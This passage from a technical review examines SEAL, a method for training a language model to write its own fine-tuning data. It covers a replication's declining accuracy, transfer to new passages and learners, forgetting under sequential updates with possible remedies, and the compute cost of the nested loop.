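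Cheong and colleagues propose an explanation based on length. A long rewrite covers more facts but gives the model more chances to distort one, for instance by replacing an exact term with a near-synonym. If a distorted fact lowers the score more than a missing one, the filter will favor short rewrites, and the model will gradually learn to compress the passage. A list of implications is less risky because the model can add a statement without rewording the earlier ones.

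The average lengths partly fit this. Over the four rounds, rewrites of the test passages shrank from 2,478 characters to 1,827, while lists of implications grew from 2,263 to 3,200. But nearly all the shrinking happened in the first two rounds. From round 2 to round 4, the rewrites lost only about 50 characters, or 3 percent, yet accuracy fell by another 4.9 points, half the total decline. Something else must have contributed to that later drop.

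The hypothesis also doesn't explain why the filter didn't help. The filter keeps the rewrites with the highest post-update scores, so imitating them should raise the average score, at least on the passages used for training. But accuracy on those passages also fell, from 49.6 to 43.3 percent, which rules out ordinary overfitting as the main explanation.

Noise could account for some of this. With 15 attempts per passage and about five questions, many rewrites must have tied or come close, so the two selected may have been little better than the rest. Training on them would then teach the model nothing useful about rewriting, but could still do harm. Alternatively, the model may have become worse at learning from rewrites, which SEAL's update does nothing to prevent. Fine-tuning the original Qwen3-8B on the rewrites from round 4 would distinguish between these explanations. If it scored around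 50 percent, the problem would be the trained model rather than the rewrites.

### How much the decline counts against SEAL

The repeat differs from the original in several ways at once.

| | SEAL | Cheong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Text used in the inner loop | Passage and self-edit | Self-edit only |
| Model | Qwen2.5-7B, base version | Qwen3-8B, trained to reason |
| Settings for the fixed templates | Tuned for Qwen2.5-7B | Reused from SEAL |
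| Self-edits imitated per passage | Best 1 of 5 | Best 2 of 15 |
| Rounds | 2 | 4 |
| Grader | GPT-4.1 | Claude Haiku 4.5, shorter prompt |

Some of these could lower every score without causing a decline. The clearest case is a stricter grader, which would mark more answers wrong in every round but wouldn't become stricter as training went on.

Leaving the passage out of the training text is a better candidate explanation. Cheong and colleagues did this so that the self-edits wouldn't get credit for what the model learned from the passage. In SEAL, the training text includes the passage, so it still contains any fact that a rewrite omits. In the repeat, that fact is gone, and a habit of writing shorter rewrites does more harm. But SEAL's model gained only 0.8 points from training on the passage alone. For this explanation to hold, the passage would have to be much more useful alongside a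 rewrite than by itself.

The change of model could matter just as much. Alibaba had already trained Qwen3-8B further to make it a reasoning model, and Cheong and colleagues point out that such a model may be less suited than a base model to repeated fine-tuning on its own text. The reused settings include those of the outer loop, where keeping two winners per passage also doubled the number of examples. If those updates were too aggressive for Qwen3-8B, each round would do a little more harm, which matches the pattern in the scores.

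The repeat changed so much that the decline could come entirely from conditions that Zweiger and colleagues never used, so it doesn't refute SEAL. But it can't be dismissed either, because the passages, the template and the basic training procedure are the same. The "implications" run also improved, so the decline probably isn't due to a simple error in the setup. SEAL's published results for this template stop after two rounds, so they don't establish that its accuracy would have held through a third and fourth. And a developer who adopted the method today would most likely take a newer model and start with the published settings, roughly as Cheong and colleagues did.

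The most useful follow-up would be to put the original passage back into every update and change nothing else. If "rewrite" then improved, the fix would be simple, though part of SEAL's success would depend on including that passage.

### Other independent evidence

This appears to be the only independent repeat of SEAL's passage training published so far, and no results from users of the released code have been found. The next closest evidence comes from *SPA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which used SEAL as a baseline for a different method. It had Qwen2.5-7B generate synthetic text for SEAL's 200 test passages and then trained the same model on that text, increasing the amount to as many as 3,200 samples per passage, or 120 million tokens in total.

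With small amounts of text, SEAL's data gave the best results, which independently supports the claim that its training produces better self-edits. With more text, SEAL's data fell behind. At 120 million tokens, the model scored 74.2 percent with SEAL's data and 86.9 percent with text from a plain instruction to rephrase. Tang and colleagues' own method, which uses seven fixed prompts and no reinforcement learning, reached 91.3 percent.

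They attribute this to a loss of variety. To measure repetition, they compressed the text generated from five articles, since repetitive text compresses more. SEAL's text shrank by a factor of 19, compared with 5 for the rephrased text and 9 for question-answer pairs. That alone doesn't show that reinforcement learning was responsible, because lists of implications might be repetitive to begin with. But Tang and colleagues also tested a model without SEAL's training, using an implications prompt worded almost exactly like SEAL's. It reached 85.5 percent with only 22 million tokens, 11 points more than SEAL's data achieved with over five times as much text. The prompt can't explain that gap, so SEAL's training is the most likely cause.

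This result is predictable because SEAL scores each self-edit alone, as the only addition to the passage, and so doesn't reward the model for making its second list different from its first. That doesn't matter if one good list per passage is enough, but someone who wants a thousand would probably do better with the untrained model and a few different prompts.

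## What the trained policy transfers to

SEAL's outer loop rewards a self-edit for helping one 7-billion-parameter model answer SQuAD questions about one passage after one kind of fine-tuning. Zweiger and colleagues propose training a dedicated generator to write new pretraining text for future models. This is a much broader goal, because the generator's policy would have to work on new subjects and for models that weren't involved in its training.

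A policy can carry over to new conditions in one respect and fail in another, so the table treats each kind of transfer separately.

| What changes after training | Test of a SEAL-trained policy | Accuracy or success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The passage | 200 new SQuAD passages, one at a time | 39.7% before training, 47.0% after |
| The puzzle | 8 new ARC puzzles | 20% before training, 72.5% after |
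| The amount of data per update | 200 passages in one run, five self-edits each | 41.0% before training, 43.8% after |
| The amount of data, much larger | The same 200 passages, up to 120 million tokens | 74.2%, against 86.9% for plain rephrasing |
| The self-edit format | None found; each template had its own training run | Unknown |
| The subject domain | None found | Unknown |
| The learner model | None found | Unknown |
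| The update procedure | Changed only along with the amount of data | Effect can't be isolated |

Jyothish Pari confirmed two of these gaps in 2025, when he told VentureBeat that the group had not yet tested transfer to entirely new domains or model architectures. He thought training on a broader range of tasks might help. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* doesn't test transfer to a different learner, because Cheong and colleagues trained a new policy on Qwen3-8B instead of giving that model text from SEAL's existing policy. Wang and colleagues came a little closer to testing transfer across update procedures, but they kept SEAL's writer fixed and varied which layers changed, so their study doesn't test the writer.

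### Two hundred passages in one training run

The main transfer test is continued pretraining, which here means fine-tuning a single copy of the model on self-edits for all 200 test passages together. The model writes five self-edits for each passage. After the fine-tuning, Zweiger and colleagues ask the copy all 974 questions. This is much closer to practical use than the single-passage test, because few people want a separate copy of a model for each passage.

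| What the copy trained on | One passage at a time (%) | 200 passages together (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no update) | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Passages only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| The untrained model's implications | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| SEAL's implications | 47.0 | 43.8 |

SEAL still scores highest, and Zweiger and colleagues conclude that the policy generalizes beyond the single-passage setup they trained it in. All of these scores are low in absolute terms. Tang and colleagues found that the same model answers 91.4 percent of the questions correctly with the passages in its prompt.

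The gain from reinforcement learning is 2.8 points here, compared with 7.3 on single passages. The standard error is about 2.2 points, so chance could easily produce a gain of 2.8. The 4.5-point difference between the two gains is also uncertain, with a standard error of about 3. The experiment is therefore compatible with anything from no transfer to nearly complete transfer. Establishing a 2.8-point gain at two standard errors would take roughly 2,500 questions if the scores were independent, or fewer with a question-by-question comparison of the methods.

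If the gain did shrink, interference might be the reason, since training on one passage can disturb what the copy has learned about another. Zweiger and colleagues suggest this to explain the lower scores. But the untrained model's lists scored slightly higher in the pooled run than in the single-passage runs, so interference can't be the only factor. The pooled run also used five lists per passage instead of one, and extra lists help a model that writes weak lists more than one that writes strong lists.

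As an invented example, suppose a question depends on one fact, which the untrained model includes in 50 percent of its lists and the trained model in 70 percent. The trained model leads by 20 points when each writes one list. If each writes five independent lists, the fact appears at least once 97 percent of the time for the untrained model and 99.8 percent for the trained one, so the lead shrinks to about 3 points. SEAL's lists also tend to repeat one another, so four more lists would help it less than in this example.

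The pooled run also trained the copy differently. Each list was a single document, instead of being split into one document per line, so a line such as "He opposed it" does much less harm because the name can appear just above it. The chosen settings were three epochs instead of ten and eight documents per step instead of one. Training on 1,000 lists therefore takes 375 steps, not counting the original passages, whereas training on a single passage with a ten-line list takes 110.

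In the pooled test, the trained policy had to handle more passages, more text per passage, longer documents and much lighter training per passage, all at once. It still came out ahead, which is mildly encouraging. Rerunning the test with the lists split into lines would show whether the document format mattered, and pooling only 10 or 50 passages would show whether interference mattered.

### Why GPT-4.1's data fell behind

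GPT-4.1's lists gave almost the same accuracy as SEAL's on single passages, but their accuracy fell 6.9 points in the pooled run, to slightly below that of the untrained model's lists. This could mean that a small model writes better training text for itself than a larger model does, but it could also reflect the number of lists per passage. The June 2025 paper gives five self-edits per passage for the pooled setting in general and doesn't separately state how many lists GPT-4.1 wrote. If it wrote one per passage while the others wrote five, the difference in the amount of text might explain most of the reversal. The amount matters a great deal on these questions, since Tang and colleagues report 58.2 percent accuracy with five samples per passage and 70.7 percent with 27.

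If GPT-4.1 did write five, its lists may have been too similar. Developers train chat models to give consistent answers, while the Qwen model was a base model sampled at a setting that allows plenty of variation. Five near-copies of a good list would add less than five different mediocre lists. This is a guess that anyone with the generated text could check in minutes.

The later figures make the reversal seem less likely to reflect a property of GPT-4.1. SLT Creative lists 58.2 percent for SEAL and 59.4 percent for GPT-4.1's data in the pooled test. These scores are 14.4 and 20 points higher than in the June version, so the setup must have changed substantially, but SLT Creative's brief summary doesn't explain how. Tang and colleagues also give 58.2 percent for five samples, but they may have copied it from the revised paper rather than measured it independently.

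A lead of 1.2 points is well within the noise. With the revised figures, SEAL and GPT-4.1 are tied in the pooled test, as they are on single passages. SLT Creative gives no revised score for the untrained model's lists, so the revised figures don't show how much reinforcement learning contributed.

A stronger model may well write worse training data than a weaker one. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) describes students trained on the same questions with answers from different teachers. The strongest teacher, Kimi-K3, scored 27.0 on the test and produced the weakest student, at 19.7. A teacher that scored 23.9 produced the best student, at 22.8. Later reinforcement learning nearly closed one such gap, raising students that started at 19.8 and 22.8 to 24.5 and 24.6, but those two students still scored 9.1 and 13.8 on a related test.

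Stronger models do sometimes write more useful training text. In a long-document test by Tang and colleagues, question-answer pairs from GPT-4-Turbo gave 53.0 percent accuracy, while pairs from the weaker gpt-oss-120b gave 47.5 percent. Even so, a model's general ability is evidently a poor predictor of how useful its writing will be for training, but a policy trained on measured usefulness may not keep its advantage elsewhere.

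### A general skill or a style that suits SQuAD

The policy may have learned a general way to restate text so that a model can absorb it, by covering everything, naming the people and things in every sentence, and varying the wording. Or it may have learned to write longer lists of atomic facts, a style that happens to suit SQuAD's questions. SQuAD's answers are short spans, so a list of atomic facts is close to a list of answers.

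The two possibilities overlap, because short, self-contained statements are probably a sensible way to teach many kinds of facts. They differ when a question depends on how facts connect. Suppose one line in a list states that Jerome Wiesner was Kennedy's science adviser, and another states that Wiesner opposed crewed flights. A copy of the model trained on the two lines separately might answer a question about either one but fail to name the post held by an opponent of crewed flights. A longer paragraph that keeps the facts together could work better, even if it does worse on SQuAD.

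The existing evidence somewhat favors the style explanation. Adding the word "long" to the prompt helped about as much as training did, and the advantage from training seems to shrink in the pooled run. But the policies trained with the "rewrite" and Self-QA templates improved too, so the benefit isn't confined to lists. A SQuAD effect is still possible, since all of these policies learned from scores on SQuAD questions.

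Tang and colleagues ran a small transfer test on prompts rather than a trained policy. They started with seven prompts and repeatedly dropped weak ones. The best subset on SQuAD contained only the implications prompt and one for question-answer pairs that require critical thinking. It scored 88.2 percent, compared with 87.7 for the full set. On QuALITY, a dataset of long documents with multiple-choice questions, the same subset scored 51.5 percent and the full set 52.3. This reversal is consistent with overfitting to SQuAD, but both differences are small enough to be chance.

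The full set of prompts did well on every dataset Tang and colleagues tried. On MultiHop-RAG, whose questions require combining information from several articles, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 60.9 to 86.6 percent. So some ways of restating text work across tasks, and people can write them down without reinforcement learning. We don't yet know whether SEAL's training finds one.

The most direct experiment would change only the questions. Researchers could write a second set of questions for the same 200 passages, each requiring two or more facts, and keep only those the model can answer with the passage in its prompt. If lists from the trained policy beat the untrained model's lists by about 7 points on both sets, the general explanation would be much more plausible. If the gain appeared only on the original questions, SEAL would have learned to write lists suited to SQuAD's questions.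 Repeating the comparison with passages from contracts or medical guidelines would test another domain.

A further control could be to prompt the untrained model for a long list of short facts, each using full names, and match the length to SEAL's lists. If this text did as well as SEAL's in every setting, a one-sentence instruction could replace what the policy learned, and developers could skip the 1,500 fine-tunes.

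Testing transfer between formats wouldn't need new reinforcement learning. Zweiger and colleagues trained one policy for each of five templates, and they report results for five of the 25 possible pairings of policy and template. Testing the other 20 on all 200 passages would take 4,000 fine-tunes, or 33 to 50 hours at the reported speed if run one after another. If the policy trained on implications also wrote better rewrites, it would have learned something more general than how to format a list.

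### Giving the text to another learner

SEAL's writer and learner start from the same weights, so the policy may have adapted to that model. Fine-tuning a model from another family on SEAL's lists would show whether they are good training text in general or only for one Qwen model. It wouldn't settle the question about style, because a list that anticipates SQuAD's questions would help any model tested on SQuAD.

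The benefit of a trained writer may depend on the learner. Thrush and colleagues point to several recent cases in which training examples taught a model things one wouldn't expect from their content. If SEAL's lists work partly through quirks of Qwen's own phrasing, a different model might benefit less from them. Several developers also build their systems around one learner. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) introduces SynPro, which retrains its data writer whenever the learner stops improving, so that new text targets what the current learner hasn't yet learned. *Optimsyn* (2026) rewards its writer for the estimated influence of each example on one target model, taking that model's optimizer into account. These design choices don't show how much less effective a writer becomes when the learner changes.

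*Ask to Distill* (2026) comes closer to measuring transfer. A model writes programming questions, and a student model learns by answering them under a teacher's supervision. When the writer started as a copy of the student and was trained with reinforcement learning for that student-teacher pair, the student reached roughly 35 percent on one benchmark, above the teacher's 33.7. An untrained copy of the stronger teacher didn't match this trained writer across the three benchmarks, but reinforcement learning on that copy closed most of the gap. Training for the pair evidently mattered more than the writer's initial strength, much as in SEAL's comparison with GPT-4.1. However, the experiment didn't test a trained writer's questions on a different student, so the training could have produced questions that are better for any student.

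Results from systems that did change the learner are fairly positive. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) describes a generator trained to maximize epiplexity, a measure of how much learnable structure a text contains. Several learners trained on synthetic text produced this way, and each scored an average of 2.0 to 2.8 points higher than its pretrained checkpoint on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. The checkpoints had no extra training, so training on other text might have produced some of the gain. For a SEAL policy, the relevant baseline would be a learner trained on text from the generator as it was before reinforcement learning.

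Outside language models, *Meta-Learning and Synthetic Data for Automated Pretraining and Finetuning* (2025) uses a loop that closely resembles SEAL's. A neural network simulates an environment, an agent trains in the simulation, and the agent's score in the real environment determines how the network changes. The resulting environments also trained agents that were not part of the loop. Simulated control tasks differ greatly from study notes, but the result shows that data optimized for one learner's score can still be useful to others.

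*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) pairs writers of five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with learners of four sizes, from 500 million to 6.2 billion. The smallest writer was inadequate for every learner, and increasing the writer's size beyond about 1 billion parameters helped little. This pattern was much the same for all four learners, so the quality of the text seems not to depend heavily on the learner's size. However, all the writers came from the Gemma 3 family, and none had been trained against a learner's scores, which is the step that could tie a writer to one model.

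The same grid would work for SEAL. Researchers could generate lists with the original and the trained Qwen model, then use each set separately to fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller and a larger Qwen, and a Llama model of similar size. Each learner would need its own learning rate. The useful measure is how much more each learner gains from the trained model's lists than from the original's, rather than its total improvement. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) found that stronger learners generally gain more from synthetic text, so a large model could improve a lot on SEAL's lists without benefiting from SEAL's training at all.

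*Knowledge is Not Enough* (Tang et al., 2026) reuses reinforcement learning in another way, by transferring part of the trained weights. Its method, PaST, is meant to avoid repeating reinforcement learning for every new domain. PaST extracts a "skill vector" from a model trained with reinforcement learning on a small corpus, then adds it to the model that needs the skill. The training uses question-answer pairs that the model writes from short chunks of text, so the transferred skill seems to be more about using stored knowledge than writing about it. That would make PaST poor evidence about SEAL's writing, but quite relevant to the possibility that SEAL's training also made the model a better learner. If it did, another model given SEAL's lists would not gain that part of the improvement.

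## Forgetting when many self-edits are applied in sequence

SEAL's single-passage tests use a fresh copy of the model for each passage. Keeping a model up to date with new documents would instead mean applying self-edits in sequence to the same weights, and each update could damage what earlier ones stored. Severe damage of this kind is called catastrophic forgetting.

### Why a new update damages an old one

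Fine-tuning on a self-edit changes weights that the model also uses for everything else. The training loss covers only the new text, so the optimizer makes that text more probable even if this worsens the model's answers about earlier documents.

The mechanism can be seen in a toy model with two weights, w, whose output for an input x is the dot product w · x. Suppose questions about an old passage produce the input x₁ = (1, 0) and questions about a new one produce x₂ = (0.6, 0.8). To raise the output for x₂ by 1, gradient descent adds x₂ to w, which also changes the output for x₁ by x₁ · x₂ = 0.6. If x₂ were (0, 1), the inputs wouldn't overlap and the output for x₁ would stay the same. In a language model, questions about any two passages probably overlap a good deal, since they share a prompt format and much of the processing needed to answer them.

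SEAL's reward covers only the newest passage, so it gives the edit policy no reason to avoid this damage.

Let a(t, s) be the model's score on passage s after update t. Average forgetting is the mean drop from a passage's score just after the model learned it to its score now:

    F_t = (1/(t − 1)) · Σ_(s<t) [ a(s, s) − a(t, s) ]

Suppose that between each passage's own update and the third update, the model's score on the first passage falls from 0.6 to 0.4 and its score on the second falls from 0.5 to 0.4. Average forgetting is then (0.2 + 0.1)/2, or 0.15.

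### SEAL's stream of eight passages

Zweiger and colleagues tested forgetting with streams of eight passages. The model wrote one self-edit per passage, and each update built on the last. They tested the model on all eight passages before the first update, then retested it after each update on every passage it had learned so far, which makes 44 average scores.

Accuracy on earlier passages declined gradually as the updates accumulated, but the model didn't collapse completely. The paper's text doesn't quantify the decline. The standard errors in its table range from 0.021 to 0.041, or about 2 to 4 percentage points. Since each passage has only about five questions, errors this small imply that each score averages several dozen streams. If two scores each have a standard error of 3 points, a drop between them must be about 8 points to exceed two standard errors, so the general downward trend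 is better evidence of forgetting than any single drop.

Zweiger and colleagues present the experiment as a baseline with no protection against forgetting. They don't describe a comparison sequence using self-edits from the model before reinforcement learning, so it's unclear whether that training reduced or increased forgetting. They also retested the model only on the passages, and a model could keep those facts while getting worse at arithmetic or programming.

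### A stream of one hundred

Wang and colleagues used a much longer stream, of 100 SQuAD passages, to test their method for choosing which layers to update. They used the instruction-tuned version of SEAL's 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and a frozen SEAL model wrote the implications for every passage in advance. One baseline applied SEAL's update procedure to each passage in turn. The difference between the two scores in the table is close to average forgetting.

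| Method | Accuracy right after each update (%) | Accuracy on earlier passages at the end (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 28.2 | 28.2 | 0 |
| SEAL's procedure, in sequence | 13.7 | 1.3 | 12.4 |
| Always update the last ten layers | 28.8 | 20.1 | 8.7 |
| Learned choice of layers, no penalty for forgetting | 34.3 | 14.6 | 19.7 |
| Learned choice of layers, with penalty | 35.4 | 20.5 | 14.9 |

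SEAL's procedure collapsed here. By the end of the stream, the model answered only 1.3 percent of the questions about earlier passages, far fewer than before the first update, so the updates had evidently damaged its ability to answer questions at all. Even when tested on each passage right after updating on it, the model averaged only 13.7 percent, because it was already damaged by the time it reached most passages. The collapse happened at a learning rate of 0.0002, a fifth of SEAL's. The gradual decline seen over eight updates therefore does not predict what happens over a hundred.

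Average forgetting is misleading on its own. SEAL's procedure forgot less on average than the learned choice of layers with a penalty (12.4 points versus 14.9), but only because it had learned so little to begin with. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar case. An editing method called WISE scored about the same on early and recent edits, but both scores were low, so their similarity was not evidence of good retention.

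### A reward that counts losses

Zweiger and colleagues suggest subtracting lost accuracy on old tasks from the reward. Suppose edit A raises accuracy on the new passage by 0.50 but lowers accuracy on old tasks by 0.20, while edit B raises the first by 0.40 and lowers the second by 0.02. SEAL's reward counts only the gain, so it is higher for A. If losses count fully, the reward is 0.30 for A and 0.38 for B. With a weight λ on the losses, the rewards are 0.50 − 0.20λ and 0.40 − 0.02λ, and B's is higher when λ exceeds 0.10/0.18, or about 0.56.

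Wang and colleagues trained their policy with a reward of this kind:

    r = a(t, t) − λ · F_t

λ was set to 1, so the reward is the accuracy on the new passage minus the average forgetting, F_t. F_t includes forgetting caused by earlier updates, but that part is the same for every candidate at a given passage, so it doesn't affect which one gets the highest reward.

Because F_t is an average, the penalty understates the total loss in a long stream. An edit for the 51st passage might gain 0.20 on that passage and lose 0.10 on each of the 50 old ones. Its net reward would still be 0.10, even though the model would answer about one more question correctly on the new passage and 25 fewer on the old ones. Summing the losses instead would prevent this, but then slight harm to each old passage could outweigh anything the model might learn from a new one.

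The penalty raised final accuracy on earlier passages from 14.6 percent to 20.5 percent, a difference of between two and three standard errors with about 500 questions. Retention also stayed nearly level from one round of reinforcement learning to the next with the penalty, but got worse without it. This is the most direct evidence so far that rewarding only the newest passage can train a model to forget more.

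Two other rows of the table make the result less impressive. Always updating the last ten layers, with no learned policy, gave almost the same retention, 20.1 percent. The learned policy's main advantage over that rule was in learning new passages. After training on 100 passages, every sequential method scored lower on questions about the earlier ones than the model did with no updates, which was 28.2 percent.

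### Whether the writing affects forgetting

The policy in these experiments chose layers, while the frozen SEAL model's text stayed the same. A penalty could improve the text only if some ways of writing a self-edit do less damage than others. *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) found large differences in damage between ways of writing the training text with ordinary fine-tuning.

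A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was taught 20 invented facts, one at a time, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. For each fact, a new LoRA adapter was trained and merged into the weights before training on the next fact began. In one condition, the training data repeated a single statement in two formats. In the other, it had 24 varied examples, including paraphrases, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact. After the 20th fact, the model correctly answered 1 percent of questions about the earlier facts when trained on repeated statements and 46 percent when trained on varied examples.

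A further experiment separated the effect of how the model learned the old fact from the effect of what it learned afterward. The model learned one fact and then ten more, with either kind of data at each stage.

| Data for the first fact | Data for the ten later facts | Accuracy on the first fact at the end (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated | Repeated | 9.0 |
| Varied | Repeated | 7.8 |
| Repeated | Varied | 47.8 |
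| Varied | Varied | 44.2 |

How the model learned the first fact hardly mattered, but using varied data for the later facts raised retention by 37.6 points on average, with a 95 percent interval of 28.9 to 46.3. So the text of an update strongly affects how much older knowledge the model retains, and a SEAL policy controls that text. SEAL's training could be making forgetting worse. In the comparison described earlier, Tang and colleagues found that SEAL's synthetic text was unusually repetitive, although they measured repetition across many samples for the same article, not within one self-edit. Nobody has yet used a penalty for forgetting to train the model that writes the self-edits.

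### What retesting adds to the cost

A retention penalty requires no extra fine-tunes, but it requires many more tests. With K candidates for each of T passages, computing SEAL's reward takes K · T passage tests. Retesting every earlier passage as well raises the total to K · T(T + 1)/2. With the 10 candidates and 50 passages per training round that Wang and colleagues used, the total rises from 500 to 12,750. At about five questions per test, the number of answers to grade rises from 2,500 to roughly 64,000.

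The time needed to compute each reward also grows along the stream. Suppose, for illustration, that a fine-tune takes 30 seconds and testing one passage takes one second. Scoring a candidate on every passage so far then takes 31 seconds at the first passage and 80 seconds at the 50th. The passages also can't be processed in parallel, because the winning update for one must be applied before work on the next begins.

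Retesting only a random sample of old passages would limit the amount of testing but add noise. Five old passages have about 25 questions, so a drop of 0.02 in accuracy, like edit B's, amounts to half a question.

Wang and colleagues also tried a measure that takes less compute and needs no questions. An update scores higher if it makes the new text more probable and lower if it makes earlier text less probable. They split long documents into segments of 2,048 tokens, trained the model on the segments in order and then asked it a question about the whole document. On documents of 32,000 to 64,000 tokens, their method scored 37.0 percent, compared with 23.0 percent for plain sequential fine-tuning and 29.5 percent for the model with no access to the document. These figures are rough because they had only 20 documents of that length.

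Results from O'Neill and colleagues suggest a weakness in this measure. They looked at facts for which the model trained on repeated statements failed every question at the end of the stream. The median fact retained 69 percent of the original increase in its statement's log-probability. A penalty based on probability could therefore register only a modest loss when the model can no longer use the fact. The finding also means that later updates hadn't completely erased the fact, so a light refresher might bring it back.

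### Other remedies

Few of the proposed remedies have faced a test on the kind of self-edits that SEAL produces.

| Remedy | Tests on SEAL's self-edits | Tests on ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for forgetting | Only for choosing layers | Not needed for the comparison here |
| Null-space edits | None found; SEAL's developers proposed them | Developed for editing individual facts |
| Orthogonal adapters | None found | No clear gain over 20 facts |
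| Replay of old text | None found | A long-established method |
| Gated merging of adapters | Eight-edit streams, with no ungated comparison | None found |
| On-policy learning | None found for the inner loop | Less forgetting on three language tasks |
| Self-distillation | None found | Good retention of three skills, weaker on 20 facts |

A null-space edit changes the weights only in ways that preserve the outputs for a chosen set of old inputs. In the toy example, keeping the output for x₁ fixed would mean changing only the second weight. Raising the output for x₂ by 1 would then take a change of 1.25, compared with a combined change of length 1 when both weights can move. Protecting more inputs leaves fewer directions in which the weights can change. Zweiger and colleagues cite AlphaEdit, a 2025 method for editing facts, as an example of this approach.

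O'Neill and colleagues tested a related constraint that pushes each new LoRA adapter to respond to different input directions from the earlier ones. The overlap between adapters fell from 0.0076 to 0.0029, on a scale where 1 means identical. Accuracy on the harder questions about earlier facts was 46.7 percent with the constraint and 44.4 percent without it, which isn't a clear improvement. The adapters barely overlapped to begin with, so there was little to gain. The result is also only weak evidence against null-space edits, which protect the model's responses to old inputs as well as the separation between adapters.

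Replay mixes old training text into each new update. It should suit a self-editing model, which could save its earlier self-edits, though training time grows unless the model replays only a sample. Replaying everything is close to training on all passages together, which has had mixed results. SEAL's pooled run on 200 passages raised accuracy, but when Wang and colleagues trained on their 100 passages together, accuracy fell slightly, from 28.2 to 26.5 percent. They suspect that training on plain statements prepared the model poorly for answering questions. But SEAL's pooled run also used statements, so the difference may come from the model or the settings.

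Keeping a separate adapter for each passage avoids this forgetting because no update changes another adapter's weights. The system must then choose an adapter for each question, and a question that combines two passages may need both. Merging the adapters into one set of weights removes the need to choose but brings back the interference.

*STABLE* (Hoy and Celik, 2025) uses SEAL's released code and adds a gate before each merge. The gate measures how much the new adapter would lower accuracy on earlier passages. If the drop exceeds a limit, such as 7 percentage points, the gate searches for a smaller multiple of the adapter that stays within the limit. It rejects the edit if even a tenth of the adapter exceeds the limit. With the 7-point limit, the gate shrank 41 of 84 adapters and rejected none. Shrinking an adapter also weakens what the model learns about the new passage.

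After eight gated edits, average accuracy on the eight passages was 38.5 percent, up from 33.5 percent before any edits. Hoy and Celik report a 40 percent cumulative improvement, but that figure is the sum of the gains on the eight passages, which average 5 points. With 12 runs, the standard error of the average gain is around 4 points. Gates based on the model's confidence or on the shift in its predictions did slightly worse or, in one case, lowered accuracy, but the differences are within the noise. The results don't establish that gating reduced forgetting, because there was no ungated run for comparison. The paper doesn't specify whether the model that wrote the self-edits had gone through SEAL's reinforcement learning.

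### Learning from the model's own outputs

Another approach is to change how the model learns. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of 3-billion-parameter models on math, science questions and tool use, using either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO with various settings. Among models with similar skill on the new task, GRPO left scores on six general benchmarks almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them substantially.

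They traced the difference to how far training moved the model's predictions on the new task. They measured this with the KL divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities and grows as they diverge:

    KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ_y π₀(y|x) · log [ π₀(y|x) / π(y|x) ]

Here π₀ is the original model and π is the trained one. In a small image-classification experiment, this quantity accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting, while the measures of weight change accounted for at most 58 percent. For the language models, it accounted for 71 percent.

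On-policy training keeps the divergence small because it uses outputs that are already fairly likely under the model. Shenfeld and colleagues found that sampling from the current model and imitating only the correct answers preserved old skills about as well as GRPO did, so learning from failures wasn't the reason GRPO preserved them.

SEAL's outer loop does almost the same thing, which is a reason to expect little forgetting from it. That reason doesn't apply to the inner loop, even though the model writes its own training text. The model writes the text with the passage in its prompt but trains on the text alone. Without the passage, it would seldom name Jerome Wiesner as an opponent of crewed flights, so training it to do so requires a considerable shift in its predictions. On-policy reinforcement learning can't easily replace this step, because if the model never samples the right name,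 there is no correct answer to reinforce.

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using one model as both teacher and student. The teacher's prompt includes an example answer or a source text, while the student's has only the question. The student writes an answer, and training moves its probability for each next token toward the teacher's. The student therefore trains on text it would write anyway, and the new information comes from the teacher's probabilities.

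A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with self-distillation learned three skills in turn and kept the earlier ones, whereas with supervised fine-tuning it lost much of each skill once training moved on to the next. In a separate test on news of natural disasters in 2025, self-distillation reached 89 percent accuracy, compared with 80 percent for fine-tuning on question-answer pairs and 9 percent for training on the articles alone. The model learned all the articles in one run, so this test doesn't measure forgetting across a stream of documents. Self-distillation takes about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning and four times as long.

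Self-distillation did less well on a stream of facts. In the experiment by O'Neill and colleagues, the model kept 27 or 31 percent accuracy on earlier facts, depending on the version of on-policy distillation. Distillation on answers the teacher had written in advance kept 13 percent, so learning from the student's own outputs helped. But plain fine-tuning on varied examples kept 46 percent.

Model size may explain part of this. Shenfeld and colleagues found that self-distillation did worse than supervised fine-tuning at 3 billion parameters, because a model that small learns too little from its prompt to teach well, but did 4 points better at 7 billion and 7 points better at 14 billion. O'Neill and colleagues used a model with 4 billion parameters. Their teacher was also the current model, with all the earlier updates merged into it, so any damage from those updates carried over into its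 teaching. A self-editing system built this way would have the same problem unless it kept an untouched copy of the original model as the teacher.

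## What the nested loop costs, and how noisy its scores are

Retesting old passages would slow down the reward computation, which already takes unusually long because every score requires a fine-tune and a test. Zweiger and colleagues list this overhead among the method's limitations.

### The cost of one round

Let N be the number of contexts in a round, M the number of self-edits per context and S the number of times each self-edit is run with a different random seed. The time for the round is then:

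    T = N · M · S · (t_train + t_test) + t_outer

Here t_train and t_test are the times for one fine-tune and one test, and t_outer is the time to update the edit policy. The formula leaves out the time to write each self-edit, which is spent once per self-edit rather than once per seed.

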